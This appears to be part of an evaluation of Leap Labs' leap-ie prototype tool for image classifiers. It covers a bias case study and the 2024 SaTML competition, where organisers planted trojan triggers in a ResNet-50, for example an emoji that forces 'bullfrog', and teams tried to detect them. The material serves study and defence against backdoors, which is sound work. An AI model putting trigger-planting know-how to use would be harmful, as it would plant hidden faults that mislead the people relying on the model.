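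Different methods can also produce different maps of the same image. When Cooper and colleagues used several methods to map one photograph for the class "fork", only HiPe, Grad-CAM and one other method marked the fork. They chose the photograph to show how much the maps can vary, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But someone who had run only one method would not have known that others gave different results.

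Covering part of an image with a flat grey square may also lower the classifier's score because of the square itself, instead of what was underneath. The classifier may never have seen a photograph with a square like that in it. Cooper and colleagues scored about one percentage point higher on the pointing test when they filled a block with its average colour than when they used blurring or a fixed value. They describe the best way to alter an image as an open question.

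Some researchers reject this whole approach. In SPIE's interview *Beyond the black box*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations added after a model is built are generally unfaithful to it or too incomplete to be useful. She favours models constrained from the start so that they provide their own explanations. This is an opinion, not a test result, and it offers little to someone who already has a finished classifier.

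A user can check a mask in two simple ways. The first is to request masks for several classes on the same image, since a method that only redraws the image will give much the same mask for all of them. Cooper and colleagues did this with HiPe, using one randomly chosen example of each handwritten digit, and got distinct maps for different classes. On an image of a zero, for example, the map for "nine" marked the upper curve. The second is to change the model and see whether the mask changes too.

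Leap Labs' demonstrations are somewhat encouraging on both points, though they are only two examples from a sponsored video. The frozen yogurt and waffle masks marked different parts of the same photograph. In the tank example, the mask moved from the sky to the tank after retraining, so it reflected what the model had learned.

As with entanglement, none of the documentation, Tagade and Rumbelow's paper, or their competition entry tests the accuracy of feature isolation. HiPe's benchmark results don't apply to leap-ie's default, which is a different method. The most useful test would be to train classifiers on images with known spurious correlations, such as a coloured mark in the corner of every photograph of one class, and count how often the mask finds them.

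## Tests of whether prototypes reveal a model's faults

Leap Labs published a small test of whether prototypes reveal a model's faults. Tagade and Rumbelow used two of ResNet-18's prototypes to predict where the classifier would go wrong, then checked the predictions on photographs. In 2024 they also entered a version of the method in a competition whose organisers had planted the faults and so knew the right answers.

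### Academic gowns and mortarboards

A mortarboard is the flat, square cap that graduates wear with an academic gown, and ImageNet has a class for each. The gown prototype contained a prominent light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people. Because the face in the mortarboard prototype was much fainter, they also predicted that the classifier would tend to label a mortarboard "academic gown" if the photograph included a face.

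To test the gown prediction, they collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and kept the two sets similar in image quality, setting and size. To test the other prediction, they compared photographs of mortarboards with and without faces, and made sure the ones with faces showed no gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
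| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | not given |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | not given |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both results went in the predicted direction, but chance could easily explain the gown result. With 50 images per group, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of

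√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.094,

or about 9.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +31 points. If ResNet-18 were equally accurate on both groups, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in five. It would take about 110 images per group for a gap of 12.5 points to stand out clearly from chance.

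An accuracy of 72.5% is also odd for 50 images, because it would mean 36.25 correct answers. Both percentages would fit groups of 40 images (29 and 24 correct answers), so the researchers may have discarded some images, but they don't mention doing so. With 40 images per group, the standard error would be a little larger, about 10.5 points.

The mortarboard result is stronger. Tagade and Rumbelow give no sample sizes for it, and neither percentage fits a group of 50. Scores of 36 out of 39 and 31 out of 44 would fit, for example, and with groups of those sizes the 21.8-point gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error. The gap would look doubtful only if the groups had fewer than about 23 images each. The prediction also named the wrong answer in advance, "academic gown". The average probability of that answer rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was present, which supports this more specific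 part of the prediction too.

But the face may not be the cause. A mortarboard without a face is probably lying on a table or photographed for a catalogue, while one with a face is on someone's head, at a different angle and perhaps smaller in the picture. Editing the face out of the same photographs would have tested whether the face itself made the difference.

### What the case study leaves open

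The study shows that someone can use a prototype to make a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. This is useful to a developer because checking a prediction takes only a hundred or so photographs from the web, so a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. A fault that the prototype doesn't show could do far more harm, but the study provides no information about such faults because nobody knew the full list of ResNet-18's faults beforehand.

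It's also unclear how often the predictions come true. ResNet-18 has a thousand classes, and Tagade and Rumbelow don't say how many prototypes they examined before choosing these two, or whether other predictions failed. They had no comparison group of people who made predictions without prototypes. Such people might guess that a classifier would confuse mortarboards with gowns, since the two are worn together at graduations, and by 2023 researchers already had many reasons to suspect that an image classifier would do worse on darker-skinned people.

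Tagade and Rumbelow add that they inspected ImageNet's training photographs and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented, but they give no count. If they are right, the prototype reflected a real imbalance in the data, whether or not that imbalance lowered the classifier's accuracy for darker-skinned people.

### A competition with planted faults

The 2024 competition, held at the Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning conference (SaTML), avoided the problem of unknown faults by using trojans. The organisers took a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and trained it further on doctored images until 16 different triggers each produced a chosen wrong answer. They revealed 12 of the triggers and kept four secret. Casper and colleagues describe three types:

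| Type | What the trigger is | Example | How often the revealed triggers worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | a small picture pasted onto the photograph | a smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | a texture applied to the whole photograph | elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | an ordinary object in the scene | a fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Some of the triggers worked on any photograph and others on only one class. A green star, for instance, turned wallets into orangutans.

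In the main challenge, each team used its method to produce ten images or captions for each of the 12 revealed trojans. The organisers showed these to 100 paid evaluators, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The challenge was to beat 49%, the score of the best method that Casper and other researchers had tested in 2023.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, lists Leap Labs' entry fourth of four. A team led by Jieun Yun came first and set a new record. Hayden Moore's team from Carnegie Mellon University came second, and Angus Nicolson of Oxford came third.

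Casper and colleagues show Leap Labs' exact score only in a chart, but the runner-up's results set an upper limit on it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on planted faults, gives the recognition rate for each of Moore's 12 sets of images, and these average about 45%. Leap Labs' entry came fourth, so it should have scored below that, and therefore below the 49% reached by an existing method. The same is true of Nicolson's entry, so only the winner beat the old record.

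Moore's results also varied widely by type of trojan. Evaluators recognised an average of 63% of the natural features and 59% of the patches, but only 12.5% of the styles, the score expected from guessing. Most other entrants also did poorly on styles, so part of any low score is due to the benchmark rather than the method.

Leap Labs did better in the other challenge, which was to name the four secret triggers "by any means necessary":

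| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yun's team | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Nicolson | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | correct | correct | correct | Christmas tree |
| Moore's team | correct | basket | correct | correct |
| Nguyen | correct | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

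This is the best published evidence that prototypes can expose a hidden fault. Entrants had one guess per trojan and no options to choose from, and the guess "Christmas tree" was close. The chair trigger worked on only 17.6% of images, so its signal was weak.

This task is still easier than the one a leap-ie customer faces. Tagade and Rumbelow had invented the method and knew there was something to find. Only the triggers seem to have been secret, so the two researchers could go straight to the four affected classes out of a thousand. Because the rules allowed any means, the three correct guesses don't show how much the prototypes helped.

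### Why strong natural features hid the trojans

The network had learned "cicada" from many real photographs of cicadas, and the fork was added late. Suppose that at some stage of the optimisation, sharpening a wing would raise the cicada logit by 3 and drawing a fork in the same place would raise it by 2. The procedure would sharpen the wing. If the same held across the image, the prototype would contain no fork, even though a fork in a photograph could still make the network wrongly answer "cicada".

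This problem led Tagade and Rumbelow to turn on the diversity setting and switch to the cosine-similarity objective. They don't spell out which two lists of numbers this objective compares. One natural version compares the classifier's logits with a list that has 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The similarity is then the target's logit divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared logits. With invented numbers for three classes:

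| Image | "Bullfrog" | "Tree frog" | "Drum" | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green, froggy texture | 20 | 15 | 0 | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 5 | 0 | 12 / 13 = 0.92 |

The frog texture scores higher under logit maximisation because it gives the target class a logit of 20, compared with 12 for the emoji. Cosine similarity gives the emoji a higher score because the frog texture also raises the logits of other frog classes. An objective like cosine similarity would therefore favour features specific to the target class, as trojan triggers usually are.

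The changes helped only partly. Tagade and Rumbelow thought that reliable detection would need larger batches of prototypes and careful tuning of the diversity weight, and that this might make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

The competition therefore did not test the standard product, which uses neither change by default. With default settings, the package would probably have done worse than their entry.

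All three higher-placed entries removed the natural features more directly. Yun's and Moore's teams penalised images that resembled the target class. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, ranks words instead of making pictures, and he kept the words to which the trojaned network was more sensitive than a clean copy. Yun's team also relied on a clean copy.

### Weak assumptions and recognisable pictures

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that strongly constrained images would do well because people would recognise them more easily. Leap Labs constrained its prototypes only weakly. In discussing the results, Casper and colleagues suggest that weak constraints may make prototypes particularly good at showing uncommon features, an advantage that the competition didn't measure.

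Tagade, Rumbelow and the other featured entrants helped write that report, and its discussion praises something in every entry, so its praise for Tagade and Rumbelow's entry is not an independent endorsement. The ranking is better evidence because it rests on the evaluators' answers. Tagade and Rumbelow's doubts about their own method also deserve some weight, since they had a product to sell and therefore a reason to leave those doubts out.

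Moore's results partly support the worry behind Leap Labs' choice. His team passed its rough images through a captioning model and then an image generator to make them more realistic. For the elephant-skin trojan, the caption described a plate of food with a banana, and only 5% of the evaluators identified the trigger, which is worse than guessing. For a jaguar-fur trojan that caused the wrong answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, the caption described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. Both captions describe plausible scenes but leave out the trigger. But the clownfish picture made with the same process scored 92%, so realism helped a lot when the rough image was right.

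### Trojans and spurious correlations

A low score on trojans doesn't necessarily mean that prototypes are bad at revealing spurious correlations. The organisers chose trojans because they could check the answers, and they call the benchmark a basic sanity check, since real faults often look different. A trojan competes with everything else the network has learned about a class, whereas a spurious correlation may be the main thing it has learned, as with the cloudy sky in the tank example. Logit maximisation should then make the correlation prominent in the prototype. Prototypes would be least reliable for a fault between these extremes, such as a lab marking that a cancer classifier uses alongside the shape of the cells.

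Nobody seems to have tested this on prototypes, but Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, show how such a test can work. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a breathing tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.81 for atelectasis on test images with the same bias and 0.68 on ordinary test images.

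They then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by how strongly the concept in each sentence pushed the classifier towards atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 concerned support devices and 2 concerned atelectasis itself. For a classifier trained on the full data, the numbers were 13 and 28.

The experiment tested only one planted bias, a fairly extreme one, in one class. The 13 sentences for the ordinary classifier also suggest that a user with only one model might see a fault where there was none, or dismiss a real one as normal. Unlike the gown study, though, the experiment had a known fault and a comparison model without it. Leap Labs could have run the same experiment with prototypes by checking whether tubes and pacemakers appeared in the biased classifier's picture but not in the other's.

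### Later and independent tests

There appears to be no published case of anyone outside Leap Labs using leap-ie to find a fault in a working model, and no later test of its prototypes by other researchers. The package may have had private users who did not report their results.

Recent papers on similar methods make other comparisons. Borycki and colleagues compare their method, which also works without the classifier's data, with EPIC and InfoDisent, which do need data. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a new method, EnergyDPS, with MACO and DiffExplainer. In a blind test, four people and two AI models rated sets of images for 100 internal features of a network and preferred those from EnergyDPS. A similar study of Leap Labs' prototypes would measure how clear the images are, not whether they reveal a model's faults.

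In 2023 Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they couldn't prove their method would give useful insights for every model, and planned further case studies of bias in models already in use. Leap Labs doesn't appear to have published any.
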